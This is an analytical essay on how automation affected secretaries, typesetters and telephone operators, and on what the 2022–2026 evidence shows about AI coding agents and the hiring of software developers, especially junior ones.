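Secretaries' pay has stayed somewhat below the national median. Full-time secretaries earned a median of $486 a week in 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with $549 for all full-time employees in 1999. In 2024 the median for secretaries was $47,460 a year. The bureau put the May 2025 median for all office and administrative support workers at $47,450 a year, compared with $50,980 for all occupations.

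The remaining typists earn slightly more than that group, with a median of $49,280 in 2025. This doesn't show that automation was good for typists' pay, because employers may have kept mainly experienced people or those with unusual work, such as legal documents, and the median leaves out everyone who lost a typing job.

The formal requirements for becoming a secretary are still modest, usually a high-school diploma and on-the-job training, but one common route into the job has nearly closed. A school-leaver who could type used to be able to start in a typing pool, learn how the firm worked and hope for promotion to secretary, whereas now being able to type no longer distinguishes an applicant.

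Almost all the people affected were women. In 1980 more than a third of employed American women did clerical work, and in 2000 women held 97 per cent of full-time secretarial jobs. The National Research Council panel worried that growth in clerical jobs would slow more sharply than growth in the number of women looking for work. It also warned that women often had less technical training than men, and that those responsible for children would find it harder to retrain or move. Minority women were at particular risk because many worked in clerical jobs that seemed easiest to automate.

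The employment figures don't track individual women, so we cannot tell how many typists became administrative assistants, found other work or stopped working. The number of typists fell gradually between 1980 and 2000, by about 6 per cent a year, or a little less allowing for the part-timers missing from the later figure. Employers could have made much of this reduction by not replacing women who left or retired. Meanwhile, many younger women were training for professions that earlier generations had rarely entered. Terp considers it an open question whether word processing itself helped women into management.

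The Daily Herald reported in 2026 that 34 per cent of secretaries and administrative assistants were 55 or older, compared with 23 per cent of the whole workforce. We would expect this in an occupation that shrinks mainly by hiring fewer young people, as handweaving eventually did, but people may also choose secretarial work later in life.

*US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that certain types of secretaries had some of the largest job losses in 2025 among occupations exposed to AI, while the number of medical secretaries and assistants grew fast. A single total for secretaries doesn't show either change, much as the clerical total of the 1980s didn't show the decline of typists.

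### Writers and editors

Authors and editors also stopped using typewriters in the 1980s, but their numbers did not fall as typists' did. By official counts, the United States had a little over 200,000 jobs for writers, editors and technical writers in the mid-1980s, about 300,000 in 2000, and roughly the same number in 2024. Their share of all jobs has slipped since 2000, but newspapers' loss of advertising to the web is a more likely cause than the word processor.

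Their pay held up too. In both 2000 and 2024, the median salaried writer or editor earned about one and a half times as much as the median American worker. These figures leave out freelancers, many of whom earn little from writing, so they overstate how secure the trade is for many people in it.

The word processor affected typists and writers differently because it automated retyping but did almost nothing to compose text. A novelist who moved a paragraph on the screen saved hours of typing but still had to decide where the paragraph belonged. Easier revision may have encouraged writers to revise more, just as it encouraged managers to ask for more drafts. Spelling checkers took over a small part of editors' work.

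Composing and typing were never perfectly separate in the office. A manager might dictate every word, or might ask an experienced secretary to turn down an invitation politely and leave the wording to her. A secretary who chose the wording was the letter's author, though her job title didn't reflect it. A word processor could help her correct the letter, but it could not have written the letter from the manager's instruction.

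So the survival of writers gives programmers little reassurance about AI. It shows that people who compose can prosper when a machine takes over their typing, but coding agents also do the composing. They take an instruction much like the one about the invitation and write the program.

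## Typesetters and telephone operators

A fair test of the "end of programming" prediction needs to include occupations that nearly disappeared, such as typist, typesetter and telephone operator. People who doubt that AI will end programming often list earlier tools that failed to end it, such as COBOL, 4GLs and Visual Basic. The list is accurate, but every tool on it affected an occupation that survived, so it cannot be used to estimate how often tools end occupations.

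Bessen's count of vanished occupations also leaves out telephone operators, because a few remain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3,500 operators in the United States in 2025. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) counts 182,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1930.

### Setting type in hot metal

A typesetter, or compositor, turned a writer's text into metal type for printing. Until the 1880s, compositors picked out each letter by hand. The Linotype machine let an operator at a keyboard set a whole line at once. Each key released a small brass mould for one letter. Near the end of the line, the operator decided whether another word would fit or where to hyphenate it. The machine spaced the words to fill the column and cast the line from molten metal. Since each line was a single piece of metal, correcting one letter meant setting the line again. Other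 compositors fitted the lines and headlines into a page, reading the type in mirror image.

An apprentice usually needed four to six years to qualify. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Outlook in Printing Occupations* (1953), newspaper production workers earned an average of $2.12 an hour in March 1950, 48 per cent more than the average in manufacturing. The figure covers other production workers too, but composing rooms had the largest group of skilled and semi-skilled workers in printing. The bureau attributes the high pay partly to strong printing unions. According to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012), the International Typographical Union had 113,000 members in the early 1960s and took part in 335 strikes and lockouts between 1945 and 1961.

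Typesetters are therefore a harder test than handloom weavers, many of whom did work that was easy to learn.

### How typesetting moved to writers and designers

Typesetting work moved out of the composing room in stages. News agencies began to send punched tape that could run a Linotype without anyone at the keyboard, which suited long tables of share prices. In the early 1960s, computers took over the decisions about spacing and hyphens, so an operator could type continuously and ignore the ends of lines. The Los Angeles Times, which did not allow unions, was among the first newspapers to install such a computer.

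Phototypesetting replaced metal type with letters projected onto photographic paper, which workers cut up and pasted onto a page. A good typist could learn to run the keyboard in much less time than an apprentice needed to master a Linotype. During the 1970s, newspapers also gave reporters and editors computer terminals connected to the typesetting machines. Previously, a Linotype operator had retyped every story a reporter wrote. Now the computer used the reporter's own keystrokes, so nobody had to retype the story.

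Desktop publishing did the same for arranging the page. It began in the mid-1980s with Apple's Macintosh, page-layout software and laser printers. A designer could move a headline on the screen and see the result at once. In *Out of Sorts*, a dissertation on typographical labour, Brown (2022) describes a change from entirely manual work to fully digital work between the 1880s and the 1980s.

### The New York agreement of 1974

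New York's printers resisted these changes longer than most. Their local union, under Bertram Powers, helped shut the city's seven main newspapers for 114 days in 1962 and 1963. In the settlement, the publishers won the right to use the punched tape but promised the unions a share of the savings. The union could still stop a newspaper from using a computer. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports that it demanded half the wage savings from a computer at the New York Post, and the owner gave up the machine rather than agree.

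By 1974 the union had lost most of this power. When Powers called a strike at the Daily News in May, the paper turned out to be able to print two million copies a day without its printers. That July, the union reached an agreement with the Times, the Daily News and other newspapers. The terms were simple:

- **For the publishers:** the right to automate typesetting completely.
- **For the printers:** guaranteed jobs for 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*.

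Time's *New York Goes Modern* reports that members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41. Vanity Fair describes the guarantee at the Times as lifelong.

Both sides got what they had bargained for. The Times printed its last issue set by Linotype on 2 July 1978, four years after the agreement, and the printers covered by the guarantee kept their jobs. One of them was still on the payroll in 2012. But the agreement protected existing printers by closing the trade to newcomers, who had no vote on it. The union could no longer bring young printers into the composing rooms.

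The introduction to *As the Ink Fades* (Neuschatz, 2017), an interview about the union, attributes the union's decline to a failure to adapt. It is hard to see how adapting could have preserved the trade once a reporter's typing could go straight into the newspaper. The New York printers were probably right to bargain for their own jobs while the publishers still had a reason to pay for labor peace.

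### The rise and fall of the desktop publisher

Desktop publishing created a new occupation, the desktop publisher, who uses software to lay out pages for newspapers, books and brochures. Desktop publishers usually need a two-year college degree and about a month of training on the job. Bright Hub's *Where Are the Desktop Publishing Jobs* reports that in 2000 the government's careers handbook ranked the occupation among the ten fastest-growing. It had grown from nothing to about 38,000 jobs in 15 years.

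The later figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 2020 figure leaves out the self-employed, who held a fifth of the jobs in 2025.

| Year | Desktop publishers | Median yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 22,600 | $36,610 |
| 2020 | 7,090 | $47,560 |
| 2025 | 4,600 | $55,290 |
| 2035 (projected) | 4,000 | – |

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics was badly wrong twice about employment of desktop publishers. In 2000 it expected rapid growth, and it later projected a fall of 15 per cent between 2010 and 2020. The actual fall was about 60 per cent, even if we add a fifth of the total to the bureau's 2020 count for the self-employed. The bureau's *Desktop Publishers* now projects a further fall of 14 per cent by 2035. The bureau explains that graphic designers, web designers and editors increasingly do the layout themselves, and that organisations print less.

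Desktop publishers' pay rose slightly faster than prices between 2010 and 2025, and they now earn 8 per cent more than the median American worker. Like the figures for the last typists, these exclude people who left the occupation.

Employment shrank in the rest of the trade as well. Between 1987 and a date some years after 1998, specialist firms that set type and prepared printing plates went from 70,000 employees to 25,000, according to WhatTheyThink, a website for the printing industry. Over the same period, jobs in book, magazine and miscellaneous publishing rose from 176,000 to 300,000. Cheaper typesetting probably helped publishers to produce more, but Linotype operators were not obvious candidates for editing jobs. WhatTheyThink's *Number of Employees per US Commercial Printing Establishment* again gives the explanation that desktop publishing shifted the work to designers, publishers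 and writers.

No single data series covers typesetters from the 1950s to the present. As a rough comparison, the union alone had 113,000 members in the early 1960s, while in 2025 the United States had 4,600 desktop publishers and 24,700 prepress workers, who prepare pages for printing. Total US employment more than doubled over that period.

### Telephone calls by hand and by dial

In an early telephone exchange, every subscriber's line ended at a switchboard. A caller told the operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator plugged in a wire that joined the two lines. In 1920 operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women, and it paid about as well as typing. Operators were usually white and American-born. The telephone company AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

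Connecting calls by hand became harder as the network grew. An exchange with 100 subscribers had 4,950 possible connections, and one with 10,000 had almost 50 million. In a large city with many exchanges, a call also had to pass through more than one operator.

Mechanical switching let callers make the connection themselves. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until a circuit joined the two telephones. Inventors had built such systems by the 1890s, but for years the systems cost more and performed worse than operators. AT&T began recommending them for large cities in 1917. Dial service reached 32 per cent of the telephones in its network by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, but the change was not complete until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) note in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that operators had once made up more than half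 of AT&T's workforce.

The telephone industry had 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930. The total rose despite the early losses to the dial because the network was growing quickly, but by 1940 it had fallen to 153,000. Anyone who looked only at the national total in 1930 might have concluded that the dial was good for operators.

### Using the date of each city's switch

In a small or medium-sized city, the telephone company usually changed every subscriber to dial on the same day. Engineers spent two or three years preparing, but the switch took only a few minutes. Similar cities often switched many years apart. In Massachusetts, Lawrence switched in 1924, while Lowell, the cotton town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

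Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences to measure the machine's effect. They searched company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when cities switched, then combined them with the complete US censuses from 1910 to 1940. Their main comparison covers about 2,800 cities with no more than 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. As in the study of Japanese silk factories, they compared the change in places that got the machine with the change over the same years in places that didn't, here cities of similar size that still used operators.

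Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the economists allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. Employment among young women had followed similar trends in both groups of cities before the switch. Allowing for expected local growth did not change the results.

The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after a switch. This removed nearly 2 per cent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women in the city. It also removed jobs that many more could have taken later, because up to 40 per cent of operators left each year. About 14 per cent of the women in this group born around 1900 worked as operators at some time.

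### The women who already had the jobs

Individual operators were hard to trace because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this by using family trees on a genealogy website, where descendants had linked a woman's census records from before and after her marriage. They followed about 27,000 operators for ten years. For most of the operators, they also found working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood.

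Roughly a quarter of operators in cities that kept manual exchanges were still operators ten years later, compared with about a sixth in cities that switched to automatic ones. The difference is modest because most operators left the job anyway, often to raise families.

Older women suffered most. Among those aged 26 or over at the start, a switch cut the share who were still operators from about 40 per cent to 27 per cent. It also made them about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. The effect on employment was smaller and less certain for younger operators.

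Among operators who kept working, the switch raised the chance of moving to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points. Their occupations typically paid about 5 per cent less than those of operators in cities without a switch. Both figures are based on the usual pay in each occupation, so they miss any change in pay within the same job.

A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had re-employed 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere, including ten in shops and eight in offices. Many had been unemployed for part of the year and then earned less than before.

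### The young women who came later

Young women who entered the labour market after a switch could rarely become operators, but they were about as likely to have a job as young women before it. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the share of young women in work rose by 0.03 percentage points. With the usual margin of error, the change could be anywhere from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 0.9. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points, so this estimate alone doesn't quite rule out an equally large fall in employment.

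The growth of other occupations makes the finding more convincing. For every 1,000 young women at work, a switch meant about 15 fewer operators, but about eight more restaurant workers, five more typists, stenographers and secretaries, and one more beauty-parlour worker. Women in their early twenties were more likely than teenagers to get the office jobs, which paid about as much as operating a switchboard. Restaurants paid less, and the typical pay in teenagers' occupations fell by about 2 per cent. The economists found no general fall in young women's wages, but with their data they could have missed a change of 10 per cent.

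Bessen's rule cannot explain these new jobs, because they did not come from cheaper telephone calls. Companies usually raised their rates after a switch to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year.

Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for women who would otherwise have worked at the exchange. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed secretarial workers before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Demand for office work was also rising nationally. Forked Lightning calculates that typists and secretaries grew from less than 0.5 per cent of American employment in 1900 to 3 per cent in 1950.

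Young women did less well where other employers were not hiring. After a switch, their employment fell in the cities that the Great Depression had hit hardest, and results were worse in manufacturing cities, where most jobs went to men. The women in the study also had choices that others lacked, because many employers refused to hire Black women for office work.

### Harm to incumbents and harm to entrants

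Automation can close an occupation to newcomers without leaving them unemployed. Dial telephones removed most entry-level operator jobs, yet young women found other work. Many had not yet chosen a trade, so they lost only one of their options. But a woman of 35 who had spent fifteen years at a switchboard had skills and seniority that few other employers valued.

The New York printers' agreement instead kept existing printers in work until they retired or left, so most of the loss fell on people who would have become printers. Nobody has traced those people as Feigenbaum and Gross traced the operators, so we do not know how well they did in other trades. A collapse in hiring of young workers is therefore strong evidence that an occupation is closing, but weak evidence of what happens to those workers.

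### Why these occupations could nearly disappear

Machines could take over these occupations because each consisted mainly of one stable task that somebody else had fully specified. For a local call, the operator needed only a telephone number, and the correct connection for that number was the same every time. A Linotype operator received finished text with instructions for the typeface and column width, and the rules for filling a line had hardly changed in decades.

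It was also easy to tell whether the machine had done the task correctly. A call either reached the right telephone or didn't, and a proofreader could compare the printed text with the original.

Once a machine could do the whole task, people no longer needed a specialist to do it for them. Callers dialled for themselves, and Linotype operators no longer had to retype reporters' stories. Years of training did not protect the Linotype operators, because their skill was in working the old machine.

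Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. This remaining work was less predictable, so telephone companies kept more of the older, experienced women. Young, white, American-born women fell from 69 per cent of the industry's operators in 1920 to 28 per cent in 1940. In publishing, somebody still had to decide how a page should look, but designers and editors could do that without a typesetter.

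## AI coding tools and programmers' jobs, 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers still wrote most of their code by hand. By the autumn of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at some software companies. Yet the United States had more software developers in early 2026 than ever. The clearest harm so far is a drop in the hiring of young people, though economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

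### What coding agents do

The first widely used AI coding tools were a form of autocomplete that suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. A coding agent can take on a whole task. If a developer asks one to let an online shop's customers pay in instalments, the agent searches the shop's code for the parts that handle payment, changes them, then writes and runs tests. If a test fails, it uses the error message to correct the code and runs the test again. Finally, it submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues check before adding them to the main program.

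The newest agents can also use the software they write. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra can create a website, check that all its features work, install and test other programs, and troubleshoot problems on the screen. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tried the model on everyday work in September 2026 and judged it a fully capable engineer.

People still decide what to ask for and whether to accept the result. In the shop, somebody has to decide which customers may pay in instalments and what happens when one misses a payment. Somebody also has to take responsibility for code that handles money.

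### Much more code, slightly more software

In the best-known experiment on AI coding tools, experienced open-source developers took 20 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. People still quote the result, but the data came from February to June 2025, and developers have since replaced the tools used in the experiment.

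METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. If AI doubled the speed of half of all developers and did nothing for the rest, and everyone in the first half refused to take part, the experiment would find no benefit. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" of how much.

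The best recent evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which could not assign tools at random but covers far more people. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. The comparison used the earlier year because many people who appeared not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately.

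The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software issued to users.

| Measure of output | Output after adopting all three tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
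| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

With AI, these developers produced 17 times as many lines of code but released only 30 per cent more software, so counting lines would overstate their gain in productivity. The number of releases may not measure useful output well either, since a release can contain a major new feature or a single correction.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human effort is 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and at 0.25 it is difficult. In a simplified version of their model, let X be the amount of code, H the human effort spent on the next stage, and Y the finished output. If the two inputs have equal weight and all three quantities start at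 1, then

Y = (X^−3 / 2 + H^−3 / 2)^(−1/3)

If X triples and H stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. If X grows without limit, output rises by only 26 per cent. Further gains require faster review or letting AI do the reviewing too.

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they started an ambitious project. This is less likely to explain the results because Demirer and colleagues found no difference in earlier trends between adopters and the comparison group. Their data come mostly from public projects, so they don't cover the private software that many professionals work on. But Chen and Stratton's study of firms, described in the first section, also found that slow reviews limited the gains from agents.

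Most earlier studies of AI's effect on productivity, in coding and other work, found gains of 15 to 50 per cent. Those results mainly apply to autocomplete and chatbots. They are no longer a good guide to how much code a developer can produce, but they may still be close to the gain in finished software.

### Code written by hand

In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. This came true at Anthropic but took a little longer. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* reports that by October 2025 Amodei considered it "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. He added that such a company usually needs just as many software engineers.

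In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in documents it filed before selling shares to the public, that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives both figures. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so it is better evidence than an interview, though Anthropic still has an interest in making Claude look impressive.

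The 45-fold increase is weak evidence of how much useful software the engineers produced. According to The Decoder, Anthropic put the increase at eightfold in the second quarter of 2026. If both figures measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months, which is hard to believe unless "output" means the volume of code.

Claude's share of the code is also much larger than its share of the decisions. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a company estimate that Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. In 1958, FORTRAN likewise produced most of the code but did a much smaller part of the job.

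Anthropic is not a typical employer, and other companies report lower shares of AI-written code. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, said in 2026 that AI generated 65 per cent of its new code. Hand-coding has therefore declined sharply at companies that use the tools heavily, but these figures don't measure how much code people still write by hand elsewhere.

### Programmers and software developers since 2000

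The number of American programmers fell between 2000 and 2019 while the number of software developers more than doubled (see the first section). More recent figures continue the pattern. The numbers for 2022 are calculated from employment shares in *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists. The latest count of developers comes from *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026).

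| Year | Programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 700,000 | about 700,000 |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 1.71 million |
| 2022 | about 460,000 | about 2.2 million |
| February 2026 | – | 2.5 million |

The number of programmers has fallen since 2022, and the Washington Post reported in March 2025 that it had dropped by more than a quarter in two years. In its employment projections, which rely mainly on employers' reports, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 121,000 programmers and 1.7 million software developers in 2024. Household surveys give a much higher number of programmers, possibly because some people who call themselves programmers have a different title in their employer's records.

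Most of the long decline in programmers' jobs came before ChatGPT. Writing code to someone else's design was the programming work that companies could most easily send abroad or speed up with better tools. Many employers also began to expect one person to both design and code a program, and called that person a developer or engineer.

The official definitions exaggerate the difference between programmers and software developers. Crane and Soto point out that the government's list of tasks for developers suggests they hardly code, but developers' own descriptions of their duties show that they code a great deal. So a fall in the number of programmers and growth in the number of developers don't mean that fewer people write software or that the work has moved from coding to design.

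Bessen calculates that the United States has gained over 400,000 software developers since ChatGPT's release. So far, this growth contradicts the "end of programming" prediction as it applies to jobs. But employment may still be lower than it would have been without AI.

### Slower growth in coding jobs

Crane and Soto tested whether growth in the number of coders changed after ChatGPT's release. They grouped the occupations in which programming matters most, including programmers, software developers, web developers and database administrators. These coders made up 3.7 per cent of American workers in 2022, or nearly six million people. Their number grew by about 4.9 per cent a year from 2015 until the release and by about 1 per cent a year afterwards.

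A slump in the technology industry could have caused this without AI, so the economists also looked at coders within each industry. If a software company loses customers and cuts a tenth of its staff, coders' share of the staff should stay roughly the same, but it should fall if a new tool replaces coders in particular. From this comparison, Crane and Soto estimate that something specific to coders has slowed growth in their employment by about 3 percentage points a year, or roughly half a million jobs over three years.

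The slowdown is consistent with Bessen's count. At 1 per cent growth a year, a workforce of six million coders would have added only about 200,000 jobs by early 2026. If software developers alone gained 400,000 jobs, the other coding occupations must have lost around 200,000, although some of those workers probably just changed job titles.

The timing is consistent with AI being the cause, and the result holds when Crane and Soto leave out the pandemic or the years 2022 and 2023. But their method can't distinguish AI from anything else that made companies want fewer coders relative to other staff. For example, a company that hired too many developers in 2021 might let developers' share of its workforce fall over several years.

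### Workers aged 22 to 25

The most influential evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP, a company that processes wages for many American employers. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and divides them into five groups.

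Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace. The headline figure of 19 per cent is therefore not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

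Firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, and did not appear in those where people mostly used AI to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge from textbooks than knowledge from experience, which would put recent graduates at a disadvantage.

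The 19 per cent figure covers every exposed occupation, including customer service, and is not an estimate for programmers. In the ADP data, employment of young people grew 13 percentage points more slowly in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap was only 2 points, which could be due to chance. The gap in professional, information and financial services was similar in the two sources, at 23 points in one and 21 in the other. Many programmers work in those industries, so the finding is more convincing for programmers than for the whole economy.

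### Junior hiring at firms with Copilot

The strongest evidence that AI itself has reduced hiring comes from Raymond and Dillon's study of 5,425 large firms that stored their code on GitHub's business service. In a simple comparison, firms that bought the AI assistant Copilot increased their software-engineering staff by 1.8 per cent relative to other firms, but this is misleading because they were already growing before they bought it.

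Raymond and Dillon found a better comparison in the dates of contract reviews. Each firm's GitHub contract had a review date set before GitHub launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023. GitHub's sales staff could offer Copilot at the review, so firms with earlier reviews were more likely to adopt it early, for reasons unrelated to their need for programmers.

Within a year, a review raised the share of firms using Copilot by 19 percentage points and reduced technical hiring by about 8 per cent on average. If the reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole reduction came from the roughly one in five firms that adopted it because of a review. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring in those firms fell by 36 per cent, and hiring of junior software engineers by 45 per cent. Neither departures nor hiring of junior staff who looked after computer systems changed detectably.

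When hiring falls sharply, the number of employees falls much less. Suppose a firm has 100 technical staff, and 15 leave and 15 join in a normal year. If hiring falls by 36 per cent, about ten join, and the firm ends the year with about 95.

The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible fall in technical hiring of anywhere from 3 to 65 per cent. It would be wrong if the reviews led firms to make other changes that reduced hiring. The data end in June 2025, before the most capable agents arrived, so the effect could now be larger, or smaller if firms have since found new work for junior engineers.

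Other studies find little or no effect, but most of them measure the whole workforce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three that found no widespread fall in employment in jobs exposed to AI. Crane and Soto cite the economists Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that generative AI had hardly affected workers' pay or employment. Such results are compatible with a sharp fall in junior hiring. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and employment across the whole sample rose by 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

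### The pandemic boom, interest rates and taxes

Several other things went wrong for young programmers around the time ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Job advertisements for software developers on Indeed had peaked in the first half of that year, at more than twice their pre-pandemic level, and were already falling fast by November. AI is therefore very unlikely to have caused the start of that fall.

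Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time online. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment of young people in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that decline had reversed the boom by late 2022, and the remaining 17 took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level.

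Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began to raise in March 2022. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive for projects that pay off years later, as many software projects do. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed group barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 per cent. Their measure of sensitivity comes mostly from older rate changes that affected industries such as construction, so it may underestimate the effect on software. But the gap kept growing after rates came down.

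A change in US tax law also made developers more expensive. Until 2022, a company could deduct the full cost of developing software from its income in the same year. After that, it had to spread the deduction for work done in the United States over five years, with only a tenth allowed in the first year. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. Now it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed $189,000 in tax (21 per cent of the remaining $900,000) despite having spent all its income.

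The gap for young workers grew from 15 per cent in July 2025, when Congress restored the full deduction for domestic work, to 19 per cent in June 2026. If the tax rule had been the main cause, we would expect the gap to have started closing, although firms may take more than a year to change their hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated their analysis without technology firms and then without computer occupations, and found similar results. This is good evidence that taxes on software and overhiring by technology companies did not cause the wider decline. It doesn't show how much these factors contributed to the decline in programming, because the analysis leaves programmers out.

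Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, and when the researchers controlled for education, the estimated decline fell from 18 to 9 per cent. Graduates may have learned less during the pandemic or faced a weak job market for other reasons. Alternatively, AI may be replacing the skills that universities teach, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

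The pandemic boom and higher interest rates together probably explain much of the collapse in job advertisements during 2022 and 2023. They are less convincing explanations for a gap that was still growing in 2026, and they cannot easily explain why hiring fell more at firms whose GitHub contracts came up for review earlier. AI has probably reduced junior hiring, but nobody yet knows how much of the total decline it caused.

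### Layoffs blamed on AI

In their June 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use three examples to argue that stories of AI causing mass layoffs in software are mostly "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 job cuts, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. In April, just after an investor had demanded savings, Snap laid off about 1,000 people and cited AI as the main reason. Many of the cuts fell on its augmented-reality division instead of on programmers across the company. When the accounting-software company Intuit announced 3,000 job cuts in May, the press blamed AI, but Intuit's chief executive said AI had nothing to do with the cuts.

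Since March 2025, New York State has required companies giving notice of a mass layoff to say whether AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none gave AI as a reason. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so. It accounted for 46 of about 25,000 workers facing layoffs, or 0.2 per cent.

This figure is probably too low. Companies decide for themselves what counts as a layoff caused by AI, and a manager who cuts a team partly because agents have made it more productive could honestly give another reason. Small layoffs don't appear in the notices. Even so, if AI were already replacing large numbers of existing staff, more than one company would probably have said so.

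Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives, in which 21 per cent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2 per cent had made them because of AI they were already using. They take this as evidence that executives believe exaggerated claims about AI. They may be right, but the employees still lost their jobs. A company that overestimated AI may eventually have to hire again, though not necessarily the same people.

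Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Their own payroll data show no such rise.

Raymond and Dillon's results more seriously challenge anyone who takes comfort from the lack of layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI mainly affects employment through slower hiring, because firing experienced staff is expensive and loses knowledge the company needs. Their evidence is therefore reassuring for people who already have programming jobs, but is of little use in judging the prospects of someone looking for a first one.

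### How much more software people want

Whether AI eventually reduces the number of developers depends partly on the price elasticity of demand for software. Bessen thinks demand is elastic. In his figures, output per developer grew 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output, adjusted for price changes, grew faster, at about 9.3 per cent a year, so employers needed more developers.

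Bessen does not estimate the elasticity, and we can't obtain it by dividing 9.3 by 6.0. People would have bought more software in these years even at constant prices, because the economy grew and companies moved more of their business online. An estimate would have to separate those purchases from the extra sales that lower prices caused. Crane and Soto also leave open whether demand for coding is elastic, but they expect it to be more elastic in the long run, once businesses have time to develop new products.

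App stores offer an early test of whether people use more software when it becomes cheaper to write. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications in four of the largest marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen slightly in the Google Play Store, and hardly changed on SourceForge, a site for open-source software. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased, and a growing share of them have attracted almost no users.

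This is some evidence against unlimited demand, but it isn't decisive. Good apps may take longer than three months to find an audience, and people have limited time each day to spend on their phones. The data also don't cover businesses, which buy much of the software that professionals write and may have many more unmet needs.

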